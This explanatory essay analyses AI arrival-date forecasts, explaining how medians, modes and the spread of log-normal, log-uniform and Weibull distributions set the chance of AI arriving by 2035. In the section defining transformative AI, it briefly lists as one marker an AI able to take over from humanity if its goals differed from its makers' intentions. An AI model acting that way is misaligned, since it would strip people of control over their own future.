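# How wide AI timeline distributions keep near-term probability despite late medians

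## What a forecast of AI arrival dates says besides its median

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or some degree of influence over the world. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting sites publish them, and people plan policies, research programmes and careers around them. Nobody can work out the exact date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. People who repeat the forecast usually cite only a single year, most often the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50 percent likely.

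A median on its own is easy to misread. Ege Erdil, for example, then at the research institute Epoch AI, thought most people in the field expected too much too soon. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put his median for the full automation of remote work (AI able to do all or nearly all jobs that a person can do from a computer) about 20 years away, around 2045, but he also gave it about a 30 percent chance of happening within 10 years.

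The two figures are compatible, since a 50% chance within twenty years can include a 30% chance within the first ten, which leaves 20% for the second. So a man arguing for multi-decade timelines thought the event more likely in the decade up to 2035 than in the decade after. This fits his reasoning. A straightforward extrapolation of revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reached his threshold for full automation in seven or eight years. He expected this growth to slow, as internet companies' growth did after the dotcom boom, but he couldn't be sure it would.

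### Reading a distribution over dates

A forecaster's probability distribution divides 100% among the possible arrival years, with some set aside if she thinks AI may never arrive. The mode is the year she considers most likely. The median is the year by which she puts the chance of arrival at 50%. Her 80% interval runs from the year by which she puts that chance at 10% to the year by which she puts it at 90%, and she expects the true date to fall outside it one time in five. The left tail is the early end of the distribution, which in arguments about the next decade means the probability on 2035 and before.

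Forecasters often plot the cumulative probability that AI will have arrived by each date, rather than the probability that it arrives in each year. This curve starts at zero today, never falls, and climbs towards 100 percent, but levels off below that if the forecaster leaves some probability for AI never arriving. Arrival is likely in the years where the curve is steep and unlikely where it is nearly flat. To find the probability of arrival by a given date, such as the end of 2035, a reader goes up from that date to the curve and then across to the probability axis. Going across from a probability, such as 50 percent, and then down gives the date when the chance of arrival reaches that level.

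The probability of AI arriving by a given year and the year by which it reaches a given probability are read from the same curve, so they should agree, but people's answers often don't. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which forecasts differed greatly depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability or the reverse. Stated opinions about the next decade therefore partly reflect how the question was asked.

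### Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*, is usually placed at the opposite end of the debate from Erdil. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives December 2030 as the median of his early-2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes the rest of the distribution and calculates how much of it falls in each US presidential term. The cumulative figures, starting with the earliest term, are as follows.

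| Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | 10% |
| End of 2028 (the mode) | 27% |
| December 2030 (the median) | 50% |
| January 2033 (end of the next presidential term) | 63% |
| January 2037 (end of the term after that) | 76% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% |

If a journalist had asked Kokotajlo for a single year, he could truthfully have said 2028, since he thought no other year was more likely. But he also thought there was a 73 percent chance that the AI would not have arrived by the end of 2028. He could instead have said 2030, but Ord objects that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. Or he could have given his 80 percent interval, from 2027 to some time after 2050, which sounds as if he doesn't know. Ord imagines a smart policy maker who grasps the distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea, since the AI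 could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast. A 63 percent chance of arrival before January 2033 is a strong claim, and many people would bet against it.

Confusion between these numbers has already led to bad reporting. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers wrote that its authors had pushed back their date. They had to some extent, as Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months. But the AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the authors' old mode with new figures based on medians. Part of the reported delay came from the difference between the two statistics and would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

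Kokotajlo has since moved the other way. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median about a year and a half earlier, and in August the project reported that its forecasts had shortened slightly again.

### Why the late side is longer

In the early 2026 distribution, 40 percent of the probability lies in the three or four years before the median, while the next 40 percent is spread over at least twenty years after it. Ord finds the same lopsided shape, over different time spans, in his own forecast and in 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

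Some of the asymmetry in these forecasts is unavoidable. An event that hasn't happened yet can't happen in the past, so the early side of the distribution stops at the present, while the late side has no such limit. If the median is 19 years away, arrival can come at most 19 years before the median, but it can come 50 or 200 years after it. A symmetrical bell curve therefore doesn't suit these dates. If one centred on 2045 gives 10 percent probability to dates after 2100, it also gives 10 percent to dates before 1990.

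For a fixed median, a longer right tail can't reduce the total probability of AI arriving before the median date. Half the probability always falls between now and then, but it can be spread across those years in different ways.

The slowing growth of AI's inputs adds to the skew. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a milestone needs ten times today's computing power or a hundred times. That uncertainty spans a few years while the computing power devoted to AI grows quickly, but it can span decades once growth slows. The AI Futures Project told a reader much the same thing, that later arrival goes with wider uncertainty because compute and the human research workforce grow more slowly the further ahead one projects. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the slowdown at about 2030, when AI will be taking a huge fraction of all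 the chips and memory the world makes and can't keep growing by diverting them from phones and games consoles.

Progress might also stall. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo put the chance of a long plateau at 10–20 percent, which partly explains why his ninetieth percentile is beyond 2050 even though his median is so near.

### The events that forecasters have in mind

Each of these dates can be interpreted only alongside the event it forecasts. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary, and Kokotajlo's is demanding because it requires parity with top experts. Full automation of remote work is defined by the jobs AI can do rather than the abilities it has. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Ord suggests some markers: AI could take over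 from humanity if its goals differed from those its makers intended, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Explosive growth concerns only the economy and means output growing many times faster than it does now. Economists often use 30 percent a year as the benchmark.

A single forecaster's medians for these events can be years apart. At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, had a median of January 2035 for AI at the level of top experts. His median for what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder was early 2032. An Automated Coder is good enough at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

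Wiblin gives reasons to expect such a gap. Programming is only one part of AI research, and staff spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over. Even if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, its progress might only double in speed, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

Even after AI becomes highly capable, its effects on the economy may take longer to arrive. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job in the world but a doubtful choice to run Apple, because it would lack experience, relationships and other people's trust. He guesses that it might take anywhere from six months to twenty years to be able to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If he is right, we could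 infer little about the economy of 2035 from a forecast that superintelligence will exist in some data centre by then.

Erdil puts explosive growth late in the sequence as well. He expects no substantial acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, whereas *AI 2027* has AI speeding up its own development first. If one event has to come before another, the earlier event must be at least as likely as the later one by any given date. A forecaster could therefore consistently give a 25 percent chance to broad automation by 2035 and a 5 percent chance to explosive growth by 2035. Two forecasters don't necessarily disagree if one gives the 5 percent estimate for explosive growth and the other gives the 25 percent estimate for broad automation.

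Small changes in a question's wording can shift a forecast as much as real differences in the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project notes that the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. Since occupations seem to be made up of tasks, the gap of about seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled probability distribution in mind.

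Comparisons between forecasters have the same problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares fifteen forecasts, including Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, under a single definition of AGI, but acknowledges that the definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Such a chart is better evidence of whether each forecaster's dates are getting earlier or later than of how much any two forecasters differ.

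A forecast's dates also depend on the conditions it assumes. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes any government intervention to slow it, so the project's dates without that assumption should, if anything, be later.

### Why people argue about ten percent

Much of the dispute about the next decade is over whether the chance of AI arriving by the end of 2035 is above or below ten percent. A left tail smaller than that counts as narrow. Ord uses a comparison to explain why even a minority chance should matter. A mayor hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts find that outcome credible too. The mayor is clearly being irresponsible, because uncertainty among experts doesn't entitle anyone to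 pick the credible outcome that suits them.

The comparison supports the principle better than the number, because a 20 percent risk in one year is a far greater danger than a 10 percent risk over nine. If the volcano's yearly risk stays constant, the chance of an eruption within nine years is 87 percent, while 10 percent over nine years works out at about 1.2 percent a year. Ord uses a version closer to the case of AI in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. In that version, some experts say the eruption could come within a year and others say ten years or more, so the town needs an evacuation plan for the first possibility and earthworks for the second.

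Ten percent is a somewhat customary threshold. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, in a forecast that the AI Futures Project quotes, gave "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2060. Ten percent also marks the lower end of an 80% interval, so a forecaster who gives less than a 10% chance of arrival by 2035 places the whole period up to then outside that interval. If forecasters usually quoted 90% intervals, they would presumably argue about 5% instead. Both figures are conventions. How small a chance is worth preparing for depends on how bad the event would be and how much the preparations cost, so a mayor might reasonably start preparing for a large enough volcanic eruption at 2%.

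## How the median and the spread set the probability by 2035

A forecaster whose median is the end of 2045 has put half her probability on the next 19 years. Her left tail is the probability she gives to the first nine of those years, through the end of 2035, and it could be anything from zero to nearly 50 percent. It depends on how far from 2045 she thinks the true date might be, and we can calculate it from that spread with a little algebra.

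### Measuring errors as ratios

Distance from the 2045 median is better measured in ratios than in years because the possible dates are so lopsided. If AI comes after 9.5 years, the wait is half the median, and if it comes after 38 years, the wait is double. A log-normal distribution places these two waits equally far from the median, and however wide it gets, it never puts any probability on the past.

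There is also a reason to expect errors of this kind. The sum of many small influences tends to follow a bell curve, so when influences multiply, the logarithm of the result tends to follow one, which makes the result log-normal. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, argue that causes in nature multiply far more often than scientists' habits of reporting data suggest. Engineers use the log-normal for component lifetimes on similar grounds. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, sketches the argument for processes such as corrosion and crack growth. If the damage at each moment grows in proportion to the damage already there, the time to failure should be roughly log-normal.

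The wait for AI is a little like a product of uncertain quantities. Suppose a milestone needs a certain number of doublings in computing power, and each doubling takes a certain number of years. The wait is the number of doublings times the years per doubling, so a forecaster who is wrong about either by a factor of two is wrong about the wait by a factor of two. This makes the log-normal a sensible first choice for the distribution of the wait, though it isn't a law of AI progress.

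### The log-normal calculation

Let T be the wait in years, m its median and σ the spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of T. By definition, ln T follows a bell curve centred on ln m. A wait is shorter than t years exactly when its logarithm is smaller than ln t, so

P(T ≤ t) = P(ln T ≤ ln t).

Subtracting the centre of a bell curve and dividing by its standard deviation turns it into the standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(z) is the area under that standard curve to the left of z, then

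P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln m)/σ) = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ).

For the end of 2035, t is 9 and m is 19. The logarithm of 9/19 is −0.747, so the probability by 2035 is Φ(−0.747/σ). If the spread σ is 0.8, for example, the probability is Φ(−0.934), or 17.5 percent. Readers can find this value using a printed table such as NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*.

The 80% interval comes from the same table. A tenth of the standard bell curve lies below −1.282 and a tenth above +1.282, so the interval runs from the median wait divided by e^(1.282σ) to the median wait multiplied by that factor.

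| Spread σ | 80% interval for the wait | 80% interval in dates | Probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.9 to 27.9 years | 2039 to 2054 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.0 to 36.1 years | 2037 to 2063 | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 6.8 to 53.0 years | 2033 to 2079 | 17.5% |
| 1.0 | 5.3 to 68.4 years | 2032 to 2095 | 22.7% |
| 1.3 | 3.6 to 100.5 years | 2030 to 2127 | 28.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.5 to 246.5 years | 2028 to 2273 | 35.4% |

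All six forecasters in the table have a median of 2045, but the first gives AI by 2035 a probability of about 0.8%, while the last gives it more than 33%.

The spread is easier to picture as a factor, e^σ. The wait has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. Limpert and Stahel propose a "times-divide" sign for this range, by analogy with plus-or-minus. For σ = 1, the factor is 2.7 and the range is 7 to 52 years.

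As the spread widens, the probability of arrival by 2035 rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Going from a spread of 0.5 to 1.0 more than triples it, while going from 1.0 to 2.0 adds only 13 percentage points. It stays below 50 percent at any spread because 2035 comes before the median. Very large spreads also give oddly high probabilities for the immediate future. The chance of arrival during 2027 is under 0.2 percent with σ = 1, about 1.2 percent with σ = 1.3, and 7 percent with σ = 2. A forecaster who finds 7 percent absurd has a reason to choose a smaller spread, whatever she thinks about the distant future.

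### The break-even spread

The probability by 2035 is 10 percent when −0.747/σ equals −1.282, which gives σ = 0.583. Any smaller spread gives a narrow left tail, with a probability below 10 percent. At σ = 0.583, the 80% interval for the wait runs from 9 to 40.1 years, or from the end of 2035 to early 2067.

The median and the 10th percentile are enough to calculate the 90th percentile, without σ. The logarithms of the 10th and 90th percentiles are equally far from the logarithm of the median, so the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. If the median is m and the 10th percentile is t, the 90th percentile is m²/t. Here that is 19²/9, or about 40.1.

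A forecaster who uses a log-normal distribution with a median of 2045, and gives less than 10 percent to the years up to 2035, must also give less than 10 percent to everything after early 2067. She may give the early years a low probability out of caution, but doing so also requires her to be confident that AI won't be very late. She has to be at least 80 percent sure that the actual wait will be within a factor of 2.1 of her median wait.

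Suppose a forecaster says that AI is 19 years away, give or take a factor of two. Her probability of arrival by 2035 is 8.4% if she means an 80% interval, and 14% if she means the two-thirds range that scientists usually report.

The break-even interval is 31 years wide. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord notes that the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 had different medians, but every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

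Ord's forecast for transformative AI provides a rough test of the symmetry. His median is 2038, about 12 years away, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A forecast that was symmetrical in ratios would pair 3 years with 12²/3, or 48 years, so his late side is about twice as long as the log-normal allows. The early side, which is the one that matters for questions about the next decade, fits much better. A log-normal with his median and his 3-year lower end gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, and he puts it at about 1 in 5.

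### Equal probability for each doubling

A log-normal still has a hump in the middle. A forecaster who knows very little might prefer a log-uniform distribution, which gives the same probability to every doubling of the wait between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. The probability of arrival within t years is then the number of doublings between a and t divided by the number between a and b:

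F(t) = ln(t/a)/ln(b/a).

The median wait is the square root of a × b. For the median to stay at 19 years, a × b must equal 361, so choosing one bound determines the other.

Bounds of 1 and 361 years span about eight and a half doublings. A little over three of them come before the nine-year mark, so the probability by 2035 is 37 percent. Bounds of 3 and 120 years give 30 percent, and bounds of 5 and 72 years give 22 percent.

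These figures are somewhat higher than a log-normal of similar width would give. The distribution with bounds of 5 and 72 years has an 80% interval from 6.5 to 55 years. A log-normal with the same interval gives a probability by 2035 of 18.5 percent instead of 22 percent, because it puts more probability near the median and less on either side.

The probability by 2035 falls below 10 percent only if the upper bound is less than about 6.5 times the lower one. At that ratio, the bounds are 7.5 and 48.4 years, so the forecaster is certain that AI will arrive between mid-2034 and early 2075. Her 80% interval again runs from the end of 2035 to early 2067, because the log-uniform, like the log-normal, is symmetric in ratios.

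Some real forecasts come close to this shape. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, published the answers of eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety. Their milestone was AI that could pass for human when expert-assisted people competed against it and the judges were trying to unmask it. On average the eight gave 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. A reader with the username EdoArad plotted the answers against the logarithm of the years since 2022 and found that they lay near a straight line. The formula he fitted was

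P = log₁₀(year − 2022)/2 − 0.15.

A straight line on that scale is a log-uniform distribution. This one rises from zero at 2 years to 100 percent at 200 years, with a median of 20 years, almost the same as in the 2045 example. It gives a 33 percent probability within nine years. EdoArad pointed out that the line can't be exactly right, since real probabilities must level off as they approach 0 and 1. But its bounds came from the forecasters' answers, so they are better evidence of what people with a 20-year median believe than bounds picked for a worked example.

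### Bell curves and flat distributions in ordinary years

Measuring in ratios stretches the late side of the distribution, which could by itself produce the conclusion. We can check this with distributions that are symmetrical in ordinary years.

For a normal distribution centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of s years, the probability by 2035 is Φ(−10/s), which is below 10 percent when s is less than 7.8. A uniform distribution centred on 2045 gives less than 10 percent when it extends less than 12.5 years to either side, which leaves no probability before the middle of 2033 or after the middle of 2058. If the forecaster instead spreads her probability evenly over the next 38 years, 24 percent (9/38) of it falls by 2035.

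| Shape | Widest version with no more than 10% by 2035 | 80% interval at that width |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | standard deviation of 7.8 years | end of 2035 to end of 2055 |
| Uniform | from 6.5 to 31.5 years | end of 2035 to end of 2055 |
| Log-normal | σ of 0.583 | end of 2035 to early 2067 |
| Log-uniform | from 7.5 to 48.4 years | end of 2035 to early 2067 |

Thinking in ratios rather than ordinary years makes a low probability by 2035 easier to defend, because the forecaster's 80% interval can span three decades instead of two. "2045, give or take ten years" gives 10 percent by 2035 if the speaker means an 80% interval, and 16 percent if she means one standard deviation.

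As a normal curve widens, it soon assigns substantial probability to dates that have already passed. With a standard deviation of 15 years, 25 percent of the probability falls before the end of 2035, but 10 of those 25 percentage points fall before today. Limpert and Stahel found the same fault throughout the scientific literature. One paper reported insulin levels in rats as 296 plus or minus 172, which under a normal curve would mean that 4 percent of the animals had negative insulin levels. To check for this quickly, they subtract two standard deviations from the average and see whether the result is negative. A forecast with a 19-year average wait fails this test once its standard deviation passes 9.5 years. The normal curve is therefore usable at the break-even width but not much beyond it, and a less certain forecaster needs a lopsided distribution.

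### A minimum delay

The log-normal may give too much probability to the next year or two. A forecaster might be sure that transformative AI can't arrive before the end of 2028, because the data centres it needs don't exist yet. For such cases, NIST describes a version of the log-normal in which no failure can happen until some minimum time has passed. The only change is that the wait is measured from the end of that delay. With a two-year delay, the wait until 2035 falls from 9 years to 7 and the median wait from 19 to 17, so the probability is Φ(ln(7/17)/σ). For σ = 1 it is 18.7 percent, compared with 22.7 percent without the delay.

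Ruling out two of the nine years lowers the probability by only four percentage points, because those years had very little probability under the log-normal. To bring the σ = 1 forecast below 10 percent, the forecaster would have to rule out everything before early 2032. With σ = 0.8, which starts at 17.5 percent, she would have to rule out roughly the next three and a half years.

A two-year delay also moves the break-even point slightly. The 80% interval can now run from the end of 2035 to 2070 before the probability by 2035 passes 10 percent.

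### Starting the clock earlier

All these calculations measure the wait from the end of 2026, but the search for AI began earlier. In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treats the starting date as an assumption that forecasters must state. He mainly uses 1956, because he thinks the wait should be measured from the first serious research effort, and checks how much other dates change his results. We can do the same check with a log-normal, although his model isn't one.

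If the clock starts at the end of 1956, 70 years have already passed without AI. We therefore remove the probability that the curve gave those years and scale up the rest to total 100 percent. We then set the curve so that the remaining probability has its median at the end of 2045. With a spread of 0.2 on this longer clock, the 80% interval runs from 2031 to 2069, and the probability by 2035 is 22 percent. A log-normal that starts now, with the same median and an 80% interval that also ends in 2069, gives only 12 percent.

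The difference arises because a log-normal's probability starts at zero and takes time to build up, so a log-normal that starts today always gives a low probability to the period just after today. If it starts 70 years ago, the next few years are much like any others. With that earlier start, keeping the probability by 2035 below 10 percent requires an 80% interval no wider than the end of 2035 to the middle of 2057, which is close to what the normal curve requires. Choosing the present as the starting point therefore makes it easier for a forecaster to get a low probability by 2035.

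### Later medians, and no arrival at all

The result weakens as the median gets later. The next nine years are about a quarter of the 34-year wait until a median at the end of 2060, and about an eighth of the wait until a median in 2100.

| Median | Spread needed for 10% by 2035 | 80% interval at that spread | Probability by 2035 if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 0.58 | end of 2035 to 2067 | 22.7% |
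| 2060 | 1.04 | end of 2035 to 2155 | 9.2% |
| 2100 | 1.64 | end of 2035 to 2635 | 1.8% |

A forecaster with a median of 2060 can give 10 percent to the next nine years if she is quite uncertain, but she doesn't have to. If her median is 2100, a log-normal gives her 10 percent by 2035 only if she also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will still not have arrived by 2635. The argument that uncertainty implies a substantial chance of AI by 2035 is therefore strong for people whose median is 2045 but very weak for those whose median is 2100.

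Some forecasters think AI may never arrive. If the overall median stays fixed, allowing for that possibility slightly raises the early probability. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to "never" and still has a median of 2045, arrival by then must account for 50 of the remaining 90 percentage points, so her median for the cases in which AI does arrive must be earlier than 2045. With σ = 1, her probability by 2035 rises from 22.7 to 24.5 percent.

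### What the forecaster has to supply

A forecaster using a log-uniform distribution can get almost any probability by 2035, depending on the choice of bounds. The physicist J. Richard Gott used a distribution of this kind to predict how long things last, and suggested an upper limit of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* objects that such a distribution assigns almost no probability to any interval of ordinary size. With that upper limit and a lower bound of one year, the chance of AI by 2035 would be about one in five million. Widening both bounds while holding the median at 19 years raises the probability instead. With a lower bound of one week, it reaches 45 percent by 2035, including 29 percent in 2027 alone. Neither number is informative about AI. Sensible bounds have to be based on some knowledge of how soon AI could arrive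 and how long it could take.

The choice of curve matters too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a survey in which AI researchers each gave three points on their distributions. Adamczewski knew of no strong argument for any particular family of curves. A curve with two adjustable settings generally can't pass through all three points, and in the worst fits the point it missed was always the one at 10 or 90 percent. A poorly fitted curve can therefore misstate a forecaster's view of either tail. If she has given a probability for 2035 directly, that should take precedence over anything calculated from her median and spread, though the calculation is still useful for checking whether her answers are consistent.

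The formula is not specific to AI. It would give the same 17.5 percent chance of failure over the same period for a ball bearing with a median life of 19 years and a spread of 0.8. Evidence about AI affects the result only through the median, the spread and the shape of the distribution, and a forecaster with the right evidence can justify a figure other than 10 percent.

Suppose she is certain that arrival is at least eight years away, and her distribution after that is log-normal with σ = 1. Her median is still the end of 2045 and her 80% interval is wide, from early 2038 to 2074, yet her probability by 2035 is only 0.8 percent. The eight-year delay causes nearly all of the drop from the 22.7 percent in the first table. She would need to explain how she can rule out arrival through the end of 2034, and why the chance of arrival rises so steeply soon afterwards.

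## What a low probability by 2035 implies about the years after it

A forecaster with a 2045 median who gives AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035 has to put another 40 percent on the following ten years. This is true of any distribution, log-normal or not. She must therefore think AI is much more likely to arrive in an average year of that decade than in an average year before it, and the two percentages are enough to work out how much more likely.

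### The hazard before and after 2035

The raw percentages understate the difference, because the 40 percent has to come out of the 90 percent of cases in which AI still hasn't arrived. The hazard rate allows for this. It is the chance of arrival in a given year if AI hasn't arrived before. If S is the probability that AI hasn't arrived by a certain date, the average hazard between two dates is

ln(S at the start / S at the end) / number of years.

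Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2035, S falls from 1 to 0.9, so the average hazard is ln(1/0.9)/9, or 1.2 percent a year. Over the next ten years, S falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for an average hazard of ln(0.9/0.5)/10, or 5.9 percent a year. This is about five times the average for the first period. These are continuous rates, so the chance over a full year is slightly lower, at 5.7 percent in the second period.

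| Probability by the end of 2035 | Average hazard, 2027–2035 | Average hazard, 2036–2045 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% a year | 6.7% a year | 30 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 6.4% | 11 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 1.9 |
| 28% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1 |

Forecasters who give 2 percent and 10 percent nearly agree about the later decade. They differ over how safe the next nine years are.

The last row shows a constant hazard. A forecaster who sees no difference between the years before 2035 and the years after it should give 28 percent, and one who gives a lower figure thinks the later years are likelier. Ege Erdil's 30 percent within ten years implies a nearly constant hazard, 3.6 percent a year in the first decade and 3.4 percent in the second.

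### How steeply the hazard has to climb

Averages over a decade don't show the path in between. The Weibull distribution gives one simple family of paths:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale and k is the shape parameter. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant when k = 1, grows in proportion to elapsed time when k = 2, and falls over time when k is below 1. Ord discusses an analysis that fitted Weibull curves to AI agents' failures on long tasks and found k close to 0.6 for most models, which means that the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

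Fixing the median at 19 years removes λ, and the probability by 2035 becomes 1 − 2^(−(9/19)^k).

| Shape k | Probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 5% |

Even a hazard that starts at zero today and rises linearly gives a 14 percent probability by 2035. For that probability to be as low as 10 percent, the hazard has to rise at an increasing rate. With k = 2.5, it is 0.1 percent a year at the end of 2027, 3 percent at the end of 2035, 9 percent at the end of 2045 and 17 or 18 percent at the end of 2055.

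With those last figures, the forecaster's 80% interval ends in the middle of 2057, about ten years earlier than that of a log-normal with the same median and the same 10 percent. The log-normal's hazard peaks at just under 8 percent in the 2050s and then declines, which leaves room for AI to arrive very late. If she expects the hazard to keep climbing instead, she has to be more confident that AI won't arrive very late.

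### What could supply the rise

A hazard can rise without any change in the world. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk, with each of the eight drawers equally likely. After i empty drawers, the chance that the next one holds the letter is 0.8/(8 − 0.8i). This chance rises from 10 percent at the start to 17 percent after four empty drawers and 33 percent after seven, because each empty drawer leaves fewer places where the letter could be.

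The same thing happens when a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the next 38 years. Her hazard doubles from 2.6 percent a year now to 5.3 percent by 2045 as the available years run out. But her average hazard after 2035 is only 1.4 times the average before it, far short of five times. To get a steeper rise this way, she needs a fairly exact idea of what remains to be done.

A known sequence of steps could justify a hazard that rises later, since nobody can finish the last step while the first is incomplete. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reasons this way about the full automation of AI research in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, then automate research engineering, then automate the rest of the research. He thought the first step unlikely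 by the start of 2028 and expected a substantial gap before the second. He gave full automation a 15 percent chance by the start of 2029 and 45 percent by the start of 2033. Measured from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, his hazard averages 4.8 percent a year up to 2029 and 10.9 percent over the next four years. It slightly more than doubles, even though he named the steps and had a reason for the length of each. A forecaster whose hazard rises fivefold, starting only around 2035, would need a longer list of steps or more confidence in it.

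A large build-out could also raise the yearly probability after 2035, for example if chip factories and power stations due to open in 2036 were going to multiply the world's computing power. The current build-out comes too early for that. Wiblin puts this year's capital spending on AI at about $600 billion, and says that many AI chips remain in heavy demand six to eight years after they were made, so chips bought in 2026 will be near the end of their working lives by 2035.

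A forecaster might have a better case for a low probability by 2035 if arrival depended on the amount of computing. Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by 20 percent a year. Suppose that growth continues and each year's hazard is proportional to the number of machines, because twice the hardware allows twice as many attempts. With a 2045 median, the probability by 2035 is then 9 percent. Hazard growth of about 18 percent a year would be enough to keep that probability to 10 percent.

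The assumption that the hazard is proportional to the amount of compute is weak. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to an index of capabilities. If each doubling has the same chance of being enough when the earlier ones weren't, then steady growth of 20 percent a year keeps the hazard constant, because it brings the same number of doublings every year, and the probability returns to 28 percent. A forecaster who gives 9 percent has to explain why the hazard should depend on the amount of compute rather than the number of doublings.

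Wiblin expects compute to grow more slowly from about 2030, which would lower the hazard. Suppose again that every doubling is equally likely to suffice, and that doublings come twice as fast through 2030 as they do afterwards. The hazard then halves at the start of 2031, and a median of 2045 implies a 32 percent probability by 2035.

A slowdown can support the 10 percent forecaster's view, though, if she knows how capable AI must be to be transformative. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which runaway software progress requires more compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AI reaches month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. A delay of this size could move the forecast past 2035 for someone sure that transformative AI needs about that much ability, but it mostly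 widens the range of dates for someone who doesn't know how much ability it needs.

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI at the level of top experts has this falling pattern. His hazard averages about 11 percent a year up to January 2029, 17 percent from then to January 2033, and 11 percent from then to January 2037, based on the shares Forethought gives for each presidential term. Between January 2037 and his 90th percentile, it averages at most about 6 percent. His hazard therefore peaks and declines at about the time when the 10 percent forecaster's hazard has to rise sharply.

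### If 2035 passes without AI

Suppose the AI being forecast has not arrived by the end of 2035. As with the clock that started in 1956, the forecaster drops the years that have passed and rescales the rest. If she had given those years 10 percent, 90 percent is left. Half of that is 45 percent, and adding it to the first 10 gives 55, so her new median is the date by which she originally gave a 55 percent chance of arrival. More generally, if she had given the years through 2035 a probability F, her new median is the date by which she originally gave a probability of (1 + F)/2.

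| Forecast at the end of 2026, median 2045 | Probability by 2035 | Median at the end of 2035 if AI hasn't arrived | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 7% | late 2046 | 11 years |
| Weibull, k = 2.5 | 10% | early 2047 | 11 years |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 23% | 2052 | 16 years |
| Constant hazard | 28% | end of 2054 | 19 years |
| Constant but unknown hazard | 32% | end of 2063 | 28 years |

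The forecasters who were most open to early arrival end up with the latest dates, because they expected more from those nine years and so revise their forecasts more when AI doesn't arrive. If there is still no AI at the end of 2045, the σ = 1 forecaster's median moves to 2064, 18 years away, which is about as distant as AI looks to her today. A forecaster can therefore say "about twenty years" in 2026 and again in 2045 without having made a mistake either time.

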